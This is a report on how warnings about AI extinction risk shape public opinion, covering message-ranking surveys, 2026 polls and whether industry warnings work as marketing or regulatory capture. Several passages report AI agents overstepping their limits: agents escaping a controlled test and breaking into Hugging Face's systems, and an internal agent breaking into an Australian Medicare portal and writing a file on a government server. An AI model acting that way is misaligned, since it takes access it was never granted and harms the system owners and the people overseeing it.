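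The talk's effect is harder to judge. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may give him the answer he wants, even in an anonymous survey. Some of the 40 people who answered only the first survey may have left because they were unconvinced. The audience was also unusual, since people put off by a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would not have come. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and their median estimate of the risk was ten times the 5% that AI researchers had given to a similar question in 2023.

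### Which messages do people choose?

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare messages instead of measuring each message's effect on them. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

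Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Respondents saw each message three or four times on average. This best-worst method prevents people from giving everything a high mark, which they tend to do on ordinary rating scales.

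In a simplified version of the scoring, if a message appears 100 times and people pick it as best 40 times and as worst 15 times, it scores +25. If they pick it equally often as best and worst, it scores zero. Each message appeared about 3,500 times across the survey, so luck is unlikely to explain a large gap between two messages.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Messages about children did well however they were worded. Respondents more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the worst. Existential risk came last overall and last or second-last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

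A single message can change a theme's score. One mental health message was a first-person line about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality. People disliked it so much that it lowered the score for the whole theme, which would otherwise have been about zero. Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme generally mattered more than style, but three messages are a small sample of the ways to describe extinction risk, and a better writer might have produced better ones.

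### Why a ranking does not measure persuasion

A best-worst test shows which messages people prefer to other messages, but it doesn't compare any message with no message. Each question produces one best and one worst choice, so the scores average out to zero across the 18 messages. Some messages will therefore rank first and last even if all 18 would persuade people or all 18 would put them off.

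Suppose we tried four messages in two towns and measured what percentage of people then signed a petition to regulate AI. The figures are invented.

| Message | Rank in both towns | Signatures in the first town | Signatures in the second town |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 | 10 |
| Jobs | 1 | 20 | 9 |
| Children | 2 | 18 | 8 |
| Weapons | 3 | 16 | 7 |
| Extinction | 4 | 15 | 4 |

Seismic's results don't show that extinction messages fail to persuade anyone, still less that they backfire. A best-worst test ranks messages against each other but doesn't compare them with showing no message, so it could produce the same ranking in two towns where the messages had very different effects. In one town, the extinction message could raise the number of signatures by half, while in the other even the top-ranked message could reduce it.

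The ranking might also be wrong about which messages lead people to act, because respondents were predicting their own behaviour. In the Columbus radon experiment, many people who watched the video about risk said it had moved them closer to testing, but almost none ordered a test. People may also choose the message they already agree with. Someone who already worries about losing her job to AI will find a message about jobs compelling, but it tells her nothing new and may not change what she does.

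A ranking also gives everyone's response equal weight, while movements depend on small numbers of very active people. If a message about extinction bored 95 out of 100 people but led the other five to campaign regularly, it would finish last in a best-worst test and might still achieve more than a message that everyone mildly liked. Seismic's method is better suited to a campaign that needs a little agreement from many voters than to one that needs recruits.

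### Looking for denial

Trippenbach and colleagues believe that many people cannot engage with extinction warnings because reminders of death make them defensive. They rely on terror management theory, which has done badly in large replications. They also acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that AI warnings cause this reaction. The experiments above were mostly designed to measure beliefs and support, so the evidence on denial is indirect.

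Those results don't rule out a minority who reacted defensively, but they make it unlikely that many readers belittled the danger to calm themselves. If many had, Roniger's fearful article should have increased the share who called the existential risk extremely low, but that share fell by two-thirds. Her readers also intended to look for more information. At Harvard, only 6 of 89 people lowered their estimates.

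Avoidance is harder to rule out, because participants in an experiment are expected to read what they are given. A better test would let them stop reading about AI risk. A researcher could give people a frightening or a calm article on the subject, then offer a choice between a second one and an article about gardening, and record which they opened and how long they spent on it. If fear without a remedy causes avoidance, readers of the frightening article should choose gardening more often, but not if the article also described something they could do. Boredom with the subject would affect both versions equally.

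Readers found Roniger's fearful article less credible. This could be another sign of denial, but the article also left out every effort to reduce the risk, so a careful reader might reasonably have found it one-sided.

### Concrete harms or extinction?

Campaigners who think AI might kill everyone disagree about whether to say so. Trippenbach and colleagues want to begin with jobs, children and relationships. They argue that politicians respond to the issues voters consider important, while lobbyists and officials decide the issues voters don't care much about. Americans and Europeans say they are concerned about AI when pollsters ask, but they rank it below many other problems. Since people already care about their jobs and children, a campaign on those subjects could move AI up the ranking.

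The second step is to turn that concern into laws that would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. For example, public anger over a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot might lead to mandatory testing before release, independent audits, legal liability for developers and protection for whistleblowers. These rules would also apply to more dangerous systems. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this to environmental policy, which grew out of separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy.

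They give three psychological reasons for not leading with extinction. One is that people avoid thinking about death, but the evidence for this is poor. Another is that people underestimate exponential growth. If an AI system's abilities double every six months, they will grow 64-fold in three years, but someone who extends the first six months in a straight line will expect only sevenfold growth. A warning about the near future may then sound absurd. This bias is well documented, but it affects how close people think the danger is more than whether they think it is real.

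The remaining reason is that people engage more readily with things they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* provides some direct support for this. It describes an experiment in which stories of harm from AI raised concern more when they featured one identifiable victim than when they gave statistics. Participants found the individual stories more vivid, and this seemed to explain the difference. Extinction has no actual victims so far, so a campaigner would have to invent one, and readers would know that she was invented.

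Seismic also cites internet search data, which it calls illustrative. Between 2021 and September 2025, searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, even when hundreds of scientists and executives signed a public statement about the risk. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when they surged as the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian. The timing suggests a link, but this is one surge after one story, and people who fear extinction from AI may not search for that phrase.

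The Machine Intelligence Research Institute takes the opposite approach, as the title of Soares and Yudkowsky's book shows. It wants governments to stop the development of superhuman AI, and it is hard to reach that conclusion from a concern about jobs. A government could respond to fears about employment with retraining schemes, and a company could respond to fears about children with parental controls. These measures might satisfy the public while companies went on building the systems that the Institute considers lethal. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that a campaign could stall at age limits or symbolic bans, and that concern about everyday harms will not lead to broader safeguards unless campaigners deliberately connect the two.

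Honesty is another reason for campaigners to speak plainly. If they believe that AI may kill everyone but talk mostly about homework and job losses, people who discover their real reason may feel manipulated. Campaigners who emphasise concrete harms can reply that they also care about children's safety, and that a doctor who persuades a patient to exercise by mentioning the patient's grandchildren isn't lying about the patient's heart. That defence is reasonable as long as they answer truthfully when someone asks what worries them most.

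The experiments support advocates of plain speaking on one point, which is that warnings of extinction change beliefs, at least for a while. Such warnings raised perceived risk in Roniger's experiment, in Hoes and Gilardi's, in the Observatory's tests and at Harvard. The first two used randomised comparisons. The claim that most people can't take in such a warning is therefore wrong. Hoes and Gilardi's results also suggest that campaigners can talk about extinction without making people indifferent to bias or unemployment.

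But Seismic's complaint is mainly about salience and action, and most of these studies measured neither. A person can put the risk of extinction at 20% and never think about it again. In the 1980s most Americans thought they would die if a nuclear war came, and most did nothing about it. Trippenbach and colleagues count *The Day After* as a successful campaign, and explain that nuclear war felt real to people who remembered Hiroshima and the bombed cities of Europe. If that is right, the film is an awkward example for them, because it confronted millions of people with mass death. According to the theory of death avoidance, they should have shut it out, but in one survey the salience of nuclear war still rose.

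Messages about concrete harms do not always prompt political action. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared a great deal about losing their jobs but rarely saw it as a political issue, and they often thought retraining was their own responsibility. Fear of job loss may therefore lead people to retrain rather than contact their representative. Messages about children may avoid this problem because parents can't redesign a chatbot themselves, although they can take away a child's phone.

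The choice may also depend on which policy a campaign wants. In Roniger's experiment, the purely fearful article raised support for a pause the most, while support for regulation seemed to depend more on the belief that rules would work than on fear. This fits both camps fairly well, because the Institute wants a halt and Seismic wants testing, audits and liability. But this is only one dissertation, and supporting a six-month pause is very different from supporting an indefinite worldwide ban.

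Seismic's plan depends on concern about everyday harms increasing support for policies against catastrophe, and an experiment could test whether it does. Researchers could randomly assign people to read a message about jobs, children or extinction, or no message, and then ask whether they support retraining schemes, age limits, independent safety tests and a halt to the most advanced systems. If the messages about children raised support only for age limits, that would fit the Institute's expectation that concern doesn't spread to other policies. If they also raised support for safety tests, Seismic's indirect approach would look much more promising.

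## How did attitudes move when AI incidents and insider warnings came out in 2026?

Between July and October 2026, AI companies and their employees made a series of alarming disclosures, while pollsters repeatedly asked Americans about AI. Unlike participants in an experiment, the people polled heard the warnings in the news, if at all.

### What became public

In July, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, revealed that some of its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped from a controlled test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, neither company knew about the break-in at first. The same month, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" AI development.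 The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude.

In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads one of Anthropic's safety teams, publicly supported him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk agreed. President Trump opposed slowing down because he thought China would gain an advantage.

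Lichtenberg points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) that Coxon's warning was not new. Jan Leike criticised OpenAI's attitude to safety when he resigned in May 2024, and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", and drew about a million views. Coxon's post passed 100 million within days. One person can account for several views, and many of the viewers were probably outside the United States. Even so, Sharma's and Coxon's warnings were similar and came seven months apart, so the hundredfold difference in views is hard to explain by their content.

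Lichtenberg suggests that Coxon had a more receptive audience because many Americans had turned against AI data centres that year. He also suggests an "availability cascade", a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In a cascade, people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and they repeat it, so others hear it more often too. True warnings can spread this way as easily as false ones. The number of views is therefore weak evidence of whether Coxon was right or how many people he persuaded.

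### Awareness of the risk

The Existential Risk Observatory has repeatedly asked people what could cause human extinction, and counts those who mention AI, or something similar such as robots, as aware of the risk. According to its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the share rose from 7% in December 2022 to 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in August 2026.

With about 300 people in each survey, we can check whether the last rise could be due to chance:

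1. The standard error of a percentage is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share and n is the number of people. That gives 2.5 points for the 24% and 2.7 points for the 34%.
2. The standard error of the difference is the square root of 2.5² + 2.7², or about 3.7 points.
3. The rise of 10 points is 2.7 times its standard error, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 17 points.

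If nothing had changed, a gap that large would appear less than once in a hundred pairs of surveys. So awareness probably rose, at least among people who take paid surveys on Prolific, the website where the Observatory finds its participants.

The Observatory also thinks awareness is rising faster than before, though it calls this more speculative. Awareness rose by 0.45 points a month between April 2024 and December 2025, and by 1.25 points a month after that. The 0.8-point difference has a standard error of almost 0.6, so it could easily be due to chance.

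The Observatory itself doesn't find the 34% very meaningful, since some participants gave careless or contradictory answers. The change is more informative because the question stayed the same. However, the eight months before the August survey included Sharma's resignation, growing protests against data centres and the July break-in. The survey was too early to show any effect of Coxon's resignation.

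### Did people come to think worse of AI?

Reuters and the polling company Ipsos asked Americans several times in 2026 whether AI was having a positive or negative effect on society. In the poll that ended on 20 September, 39% called the effect negative, up from 36% in August and the highest share since polling on the question began in March.

That rise is weak evidence of a change. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, and if the August sample was about the same size, the difference has a standard error of 1.9 points. Chance alone would produce a gap of three points or more about one time in nine. Answers to a similar question moved just as far in the other direction earlier in the year. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found in February and March that 42% of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years. In its June and July survey,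 39% did.

A poll by Quinnipiac University suggests opinion had soured before the summer. In March 2026, 55% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than in April 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share was 53% at the end of September. But the question may not capture concern about this kind of hazard, because someone who read about the break-in might worry about where AI is heading without expecting harm to her own daily life.

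Views on the pace of development followed a similar pattern. In May, 71% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, in a poll for *The Economist* that Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes. Most Americans therefore already held this view before they heard about the break-in. In October the figure was 64%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), which reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. The lower figure doesn't show that people became calmer, because the two polls used different samples and probably different wording.

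YouGov found more movement than some other pollsters. It titled its report on an American poll of 18 to 21 September *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), and after a week of warnings it published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. Concern about particular risks may have grown while people's overall view of AI stayed much the same.

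### How wording changes the answer on extinction

In polls taken within a few months of each other, the share of Americans who feared that AI could end humanity ranged from about a quarter to about three-quarters. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters that the American magazine *The Argument* conducted just before the summer's disclosures. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a survey of 2,064 adults that Politico commissioned in the days after Coxon's resignation.

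| Poll | Date in 2026 | Answer that counts as fear | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Argument*, in Jain | 29 May to 3 June | AI is likely to cause human extinction | 27% |
| Existential Risk Observatory | August | Names AI, unprompted, among three possible causes of extinction | 34% |
| Politico, in The Blaze | 13 to 15 September | AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 63% |
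| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The figures in the table nearly tripled over the summer, but the later questions were also easier to say yes to, so the rise does not prove that fear grew that much. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in 50 would not call it likely, but might well be concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten survival.

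In Politico's poll, 17% of Americans thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество*, a Russian report on the poll, adds that 15% saw a very small risk, 7% saw none and 15% were unsure. An editor could therefore write that 17%, 37%, 63% or 78% of Americans think AI might destroy humanity, depending on which answers she counted.

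Fewer people name AI when they are offered a list of hazards. When YouGov asked people in several Western countries to choose the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list, only 9% to 16% included AI or robots, while 53% to 65% chose nuclear war. People who left AI out may still think it is dangerous, but less so than other hazards.

Public fear of AI may have been about as widespread in 2023 as in 2026. In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT appeared, 61% of Americans believed that AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). Politico's figure three years later was 63%. The two polls asked different questions, but given how close the results are, it would be odd to credit the 2026 disclosures with creating this level of worry.

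Overall figures can stay stable while opinion shifts within groups. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By 2026, the share was 61% among liberals and 44% among conservatives. This is good evidence of a partisan change, but it happened sometime over three years, not necessarily during one summer.

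The size of the gap between the parties also depends on the question. In Politico's poll, 70% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans saw at least a moderate risk, and 17% of each party thought humanity's destruction was almost certain. When YouGov asked how serious the risks of AI were, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called them very serious.

### Slow down, pause or stop?

The companies' calls for a slower pace reached much of the public. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed news of the calls, though people tend to overstate how closely they follow the news. Most Americans then said they favoured some kind of restraint, but how much again depended on the options the polls offered.

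| Poll | Choices | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | Slowing development would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Politico, in The Blaze | Pause development or continue it | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Four options for the pace of development | 30% stop until experts can evaluate safety, 47% slow down |

Politico's poll offered no middle option, so people who wanted companies to slow down had to choose between a pause and carrying on. Quinnipiac's offered one, and it was the most popular answer. Campaigners for a halt could accurately quote the 48% and their opponents the 30%.

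CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews with 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, helps explain why people prefer slowing down to stopping. Most worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use it to harm others. But most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, and many expected AI to lead to medical discoveries. Very few wanted to stop AI completely.

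That seems to conflict with the Reuters/Ipsos poll, in which 73% said developing AI safely was more important than staying ahead of the rest of the world. The results probably differ because Reuters/Ipsos made people choose between the two goals, while CBS let them support both. The forced choice would be more useful to a politician deciding on a law that would slow American companies but not Chinese ones.

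These polls show where opinion stood in September, but without earlier answers to the same questions they can't show whether the warnings changed it. Support for regulation was already high in August 2025, when 68% of Americans said the government should regulate AI to protect public safety, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025). In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Quinnipiac's question described a more specific policy, so the 18-point difference doesn't measure growth in support.

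### A real incident in the focus groups

The research company Engagious was testing messages about AI while the story of the Hugging Face break-in was emerging. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants listen to a script and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part.

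Both scripts moved from present problems such as job losses to future catastrophes and then to regulation. In July, Engagious cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as the reason to take catastrophe seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the break-in. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Conservatives who had regarded talk of future risks as fearmongering now found the risks plausible.

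Engagious calls the effect "sizable", but focus groups are small and nobody randomly assigned participants to scripts. The August script also differed in acknowledging that the risks sounded like science fiction and in arguing that AI was dehumanising people rather than making them stupider. Any of these changes could have helped, as could news from the intervening weeks. Ordinary differences between the groups of conservatives might also explain the result.

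Still, it makes sense that the incident would have worked better, because the break-in had already happened, whereas listeners have to trust an executive's judgement before they can learn anything from his prediction. In Witte's terms, the story raised the perceived likelihood of harm, which in July had been too low among conservatives for the rest of the message to matter. It was also the kind of concrete example that Trippenbach and colleagues recommend, except that the victim was a company.

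The July groups had already supported six specific policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and a switch to turn AI off in a crisis. The incident may therefore have raised belief more than policy support, which had less room to grow.

In August, conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and liked particular rules better than the idea of "more regulation". Some liberals liked the rules but expected companies to ignore them or the government to enforce them badly. This doubt that a remedy will work is called low response efficacy, and a more frightening story about the break-in wouldn't have changed it.

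### What people did

AI use was rising before the disclosures, even as opinions soured. The share of Americans who said they never used AI tools fell from 33% in April 2025 to 27% in March 2026, according to TechSpot's report on an earlier Quinnipiac poll. Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence* gives a larger fall, from 26% to 17%, and a rise from 17% to 24% in the share who often used chatbots and similar tools. These figures don't extend past July, so they can't show whether the break-in or Coxon's resignation led anyone to give up AI. Because use can rise while opinions are unfavourable, it is a poor measure of fear.

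Political action is a better measure, because people can't avoid this hazard by closing an account. Lichtenberg reports that the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days of Coxon's resignation. The independent senator Bernie Sanders was already working on legislation to pause AI development. But the House of Representatives was in recess until November, so there was little chance of a quick law that voters could push for.

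AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes in the November midterm elections, at 1%, according to Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling company Cygnal (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026). Yet when Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, people placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

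*The Argument* had found something similar before the summer. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two top issues. In total, 27% thought extinction likely, including 25% who did not rank AI that highly, which leaves about 2% who did both. That is roughly one in 14 of the voters who expected extinction, hardly more than the proportion among other voters. The estimate is rough because the figures are rounded, but it suggests that believing in the danger did very little to make AI a priority. Jain's title says that these voters "don't care", which goes further than the evidence supports. A voter might care a great deal about extinction but put food prices first because she thinks politicians can do something about them.

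By contrast, the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local votes on data centre measures. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that big majorities of voters opposed building data centres in their own communities. A local ballot measure offers a single action with a visible result, which the warnings about extinction mostly lacked. But people had other reasons to vote against data centres, including noise and electricity bills, so these victories are not evidence that they were trying to prevent a catastrophe.

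In a December poll, more than seven in ten voters in Connecticut, New York and New Jersey were concerned about misleading political content made with AI, according to WSHU's *Poll finds voters concerned about AI-altered political content* (2026). This concern is even further from the subject of the summer's disclosures, because it is about people using AI to deceive voters during an election campaign. The poll did not measure whether fear of uncontrolled AI had lasted.

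### Disbelief, helplessness and denial

Some people dismissed the danger. Trump said he saw no threat in AI. In Politico's poll, 22% of respondents thought the risk to humanity was very small or non-existent, and in Quinnipiac's, 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Many of these respondents may have considered the risk and judged it to be low, so neither figure measures denial.

A Russian survey asked more directly about disbelief. It polled 1,800 adults from 3 to 6 November and, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026), 59% considered fears of losing control of AI justified and 31% considered them exaggerated. Russians under 30 were the most sceptical, with 41% calling the fears exaggerated, against 24% of those over 60. In the Associated Press poll, by contrast, Americans under 30 were more concerned than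 those over 60 about the speed of AI development, so youth by itself doesn't seem to make people dismiss the danger.

To find denial, a pollster would need to show that disbelief grew after the warnings, especially among people the warnings had frightened, and separate polls of different people can't show that. Interviews can at least give examples of fatalism. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he feared losing his job to self-driving trucks, and brought up the *Terminator* films. He added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". He spoke openly about the threat and took it seriously, and he may have been right about how little he could do alone.

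### What else could have moved opinion?

Opposition to data centres had been growing for months. Lichtenberg cites three organisations that tracked opinion and found majority opposition for the first time in February and March 2026. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first quarter of the year. If people who objected to a data centre near their homes began to think worse of AI in general, the polls would have moved even if OpenAI's agents had stayed inside their test. However, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that regular users of AI were less negative than others about the technology but not about data centres, so the two attitudes are at least partly separate.

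Concern about jobs also influenced attitudes. CBS found that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about other aspects of it too. Gallup (2026) found that Americans had cooled towards AI after two years of warming to it, and that young adults had become more sceptical about its effect on jobs, among other things. A student who can't find work can come to dislike AI without hearing a former Anthropic employee's warnings.

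The disclosures also came too close together for us to separate their effects. By the time Politico's interviews began on 13 September, people could have read Coxon's resignation, Hubinger's estimate and Amodei's call for a slowdown, all within a week. On the last day of the interviews, Sanders and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon headlined a forum on AI in Washington, as Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports. Even if we knew that worry had risen that week, we couldn't tell which of these events had caused it.

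Publication dates can also mislead. In November, newspapers reported that AI had entered the top ten in Chapman University's annual survey of American fears for the first time. The interviews took place in April, three months before the break-in, according to Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*. It was also the first year the survey included questions specifically about AI, so those fears could not have made the list before.

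A survey that was already under way when Coxon resigned would give better evidence. Researchers could compare people who answered the day before the resignation with people who answered the day after. Other influences on attitudes, such as data centres and the job market, would hardly have changed in between. With 1,000 people in each group, the comparison could detect a change of four or five percentage points in worry or support for a slowdown. The two groups would have to be similar, since people who answer a survey immediately may differ from those who need a reminder. The result would also cover only the first day or two, which is too soon to show whether the change lasted or led people to act, for example by writing to a senator.

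## What happens when the warning comes from the AI companies themselves?

Many of the AI warnings Americans heard in 2026 came from people who build and sell AI. Cigarette makers spent decades denying that their products were harmful, so tobacco is only a partial guide to what happens when an industry warns the public about its own products.

| | Cigarette companies | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
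| What they knew | That smoking caused cancer and addiction | How their own systems behave, but not whether a catastrophe will happen |
| What they told the public | That the science was in doubt | That AI could be extremely dangerous |
| Who else warned | Surgeons, researchers and health officials | Outside scientists, campaigners and former employees |
| What they withheld | Evidence of harm, and plans to attract the young | Particular incidents, at least for some weeks |
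| How the public found out | Court cases and subpoenas | Company announcements, resignations and official inquiries |

The cigarette companies hid a harm that was already killing people, and their files could prove it. No AI company can have similar proof that AI will cause human extinction, because nobody knows whether it will, but a company can conceal what its systems have done. It might talk freely about the general danger and still be slow to report an incident. An executive who says that AI might end civilisation admits no particular fault and gives nobody grounds to sue, but admitting that the company's own AI agent broke into a government computer could bring a lawsuit and a parliamentary inquiry.

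### The Medicare portal

OpenAI was slow in this way after one of its agents broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages the government released to parliament in November.

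| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
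| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a security flaw | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, publicly calls it a "hack" | 97 |

OpenAI may not have known about the break-in for up to 54 of those days, since it found the incident while reviewing "billions" of past runs. It then knew for at least 29 days before telling the Australians, by emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The final two weeks of delay were partly due to the agency, which was slow to read and check the email. Government staff also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to.

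The damage seems to have been small. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that both sides say there is no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. It also reports that Albanese accused the agent of writing files to a government server, which OpenAI's first public account did not confirm. But OpenAI had already told Services Australia by email that the model created a small test file on the server and read it back.

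Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry. Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak için çalışacak*, a Turkish report citing *The Guardian*, says he admitted that OpenAI had treated the incident as a technical matter and should have contacted officials directly.

Twelve weeks is short compared with the decades for which the tobacco companies kept their secrets. Services Australia also seems not to have noticed the break-in, so the public might never have learned of it if OpenAI had not searched its own records. Still, the case shows that a company's willingness to warn about AI in general is a poor guide to how promptly it will report an incident. Within days of that email, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was publicly agreeing that AI development should slow down.

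### How fear is supposed to sell AI

Some critics think the general warnings are advertisements. In *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* (2026), the newspaper columnist Parmy Olson calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch". Olson notes that Altman spoke of existential risk in 2023, while by 2026 executives were more likely to mention lost jobs and cyberattacks. In a BBC interview, the linguist Emily Bender calls the warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" (excerpted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026).

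For a warning to work as an advertisement, several things have to happen:

1. The warning makes the system sound extraordinarily powerful.
2. Investors and business customers conclude that anything so powerful must be valuable.
3. They also conclude that only a few careful companies can build it safely.
4. They give those companies their money.

Some evidence suggests that AI companies have made their systems sound more powerful than they were. According to *Quanta Magazine* (2026), the safety document that OpenAI published with GPT-4, an earlier model, included an alarming story about the model but left out the human prompts and interventions involved. Well-known authors then repeated the story. OpenAI did not have to publish the document, and *Quanta Magazine* takes this as a hint that the company saw some benefit in frightening people.

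Other claims of power have held up better. In April 2026 Anthropic said that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release and gave access only to selected companies, such as Apple and Amazon. Olson treats this as part of the sales pitch, but she also calls the evidence "unsettling", because Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in several operating systems. This advertisement seems to have been accurate. The break-ins of the following months also make it hard to argue that companies simply invented the danger of AI agents that hack.

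The evidence on how investors and customers react is mostly opinion. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* quotes Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, who calls the warnings "part fundraising" and probably partly ego. The article also notes that Anthropic, whose chief executive is among the most prominent people giving warnings, raised $30 billion in February 2026. Anthropic's revenue then grew 14-fold in the second quarter, according to Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026). But customers may have paid for Claude because it writes good code. To credit the warnings for the growth, we would need to know how much a company with an equally good product would have earned without giving warnings.

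The theory also makes a testable prediction. In *Selling You The End Of The World*, the technology writer Karl Bode argues that the doomsday claims will get louder as OpenAI and Anthropic prepare to sell shares to the public, because the companies have to justify their valuations. On jobs, however, Ma (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* that Amodei and Altman both softened their message as the share sales approached, and that Amodei, who had predicted that AI could eliminate half of white-collar jobs, began to describe it as multiplying what workers produce. Amodei's call for slower development in September fits Bode's prediction better, although a promise to slow down seems unlikely to attract investors who want growth.

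The most direct experimental evidence comes from a few studies by Steinhart and colleagues, in which warnings eventually made cigarettes and other products more attractive. Nobody seems to have tested whether a warning about AI makes businesses more willing to buy it.

### How fear is supposed to shape regulation

Critics also accuse the companies of using fear to get the laws they want, but disagree about whether the companies want to be regulated. Bender thinks the warnings keep attention on an imaginary disaster so that companies can go on harming workers and the environment without interference. She and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that predictions of doom and predictions of paradise both exaggerate what AI can do and leave the companies in control of its future, according to Scroll.in. On this view, companies use fear to avoid regulation. Bode thinks they want regulation, as long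 as it legalises their worst practices and disadvantages smaller and foreign competitors.

Bode's version is a case of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to dominate the officials meant to oversee it. The economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who hurry to protect the public from a frightening technology risk regulatory capture. The risk is higher when the technology changes quickly, the companies know much more than the officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources, all of which is true of AI.

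Suppose a frightened legislature requires every advanced AI system to pass a safety test that costs $50 million. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.25% of that on the test, while a start-up with $40 million could not afford it. If the legislature also asked the large company to help design the test, the rules might suit its products. The law might still be worth having if the test caught dangerous systems, so a rule that favours large companies isn't necessarily a bad one.

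In Ma's summary, Amodei answers that Anthropic has supported policies that slow the leading companies and give smaller rivals an advantage. Amodei also wants a regulator like FINRA, the body that oversees American stockbrokers. Brokers fund FINRA through their fees, so people worried about regulatory capture may not find this example very reassuring.

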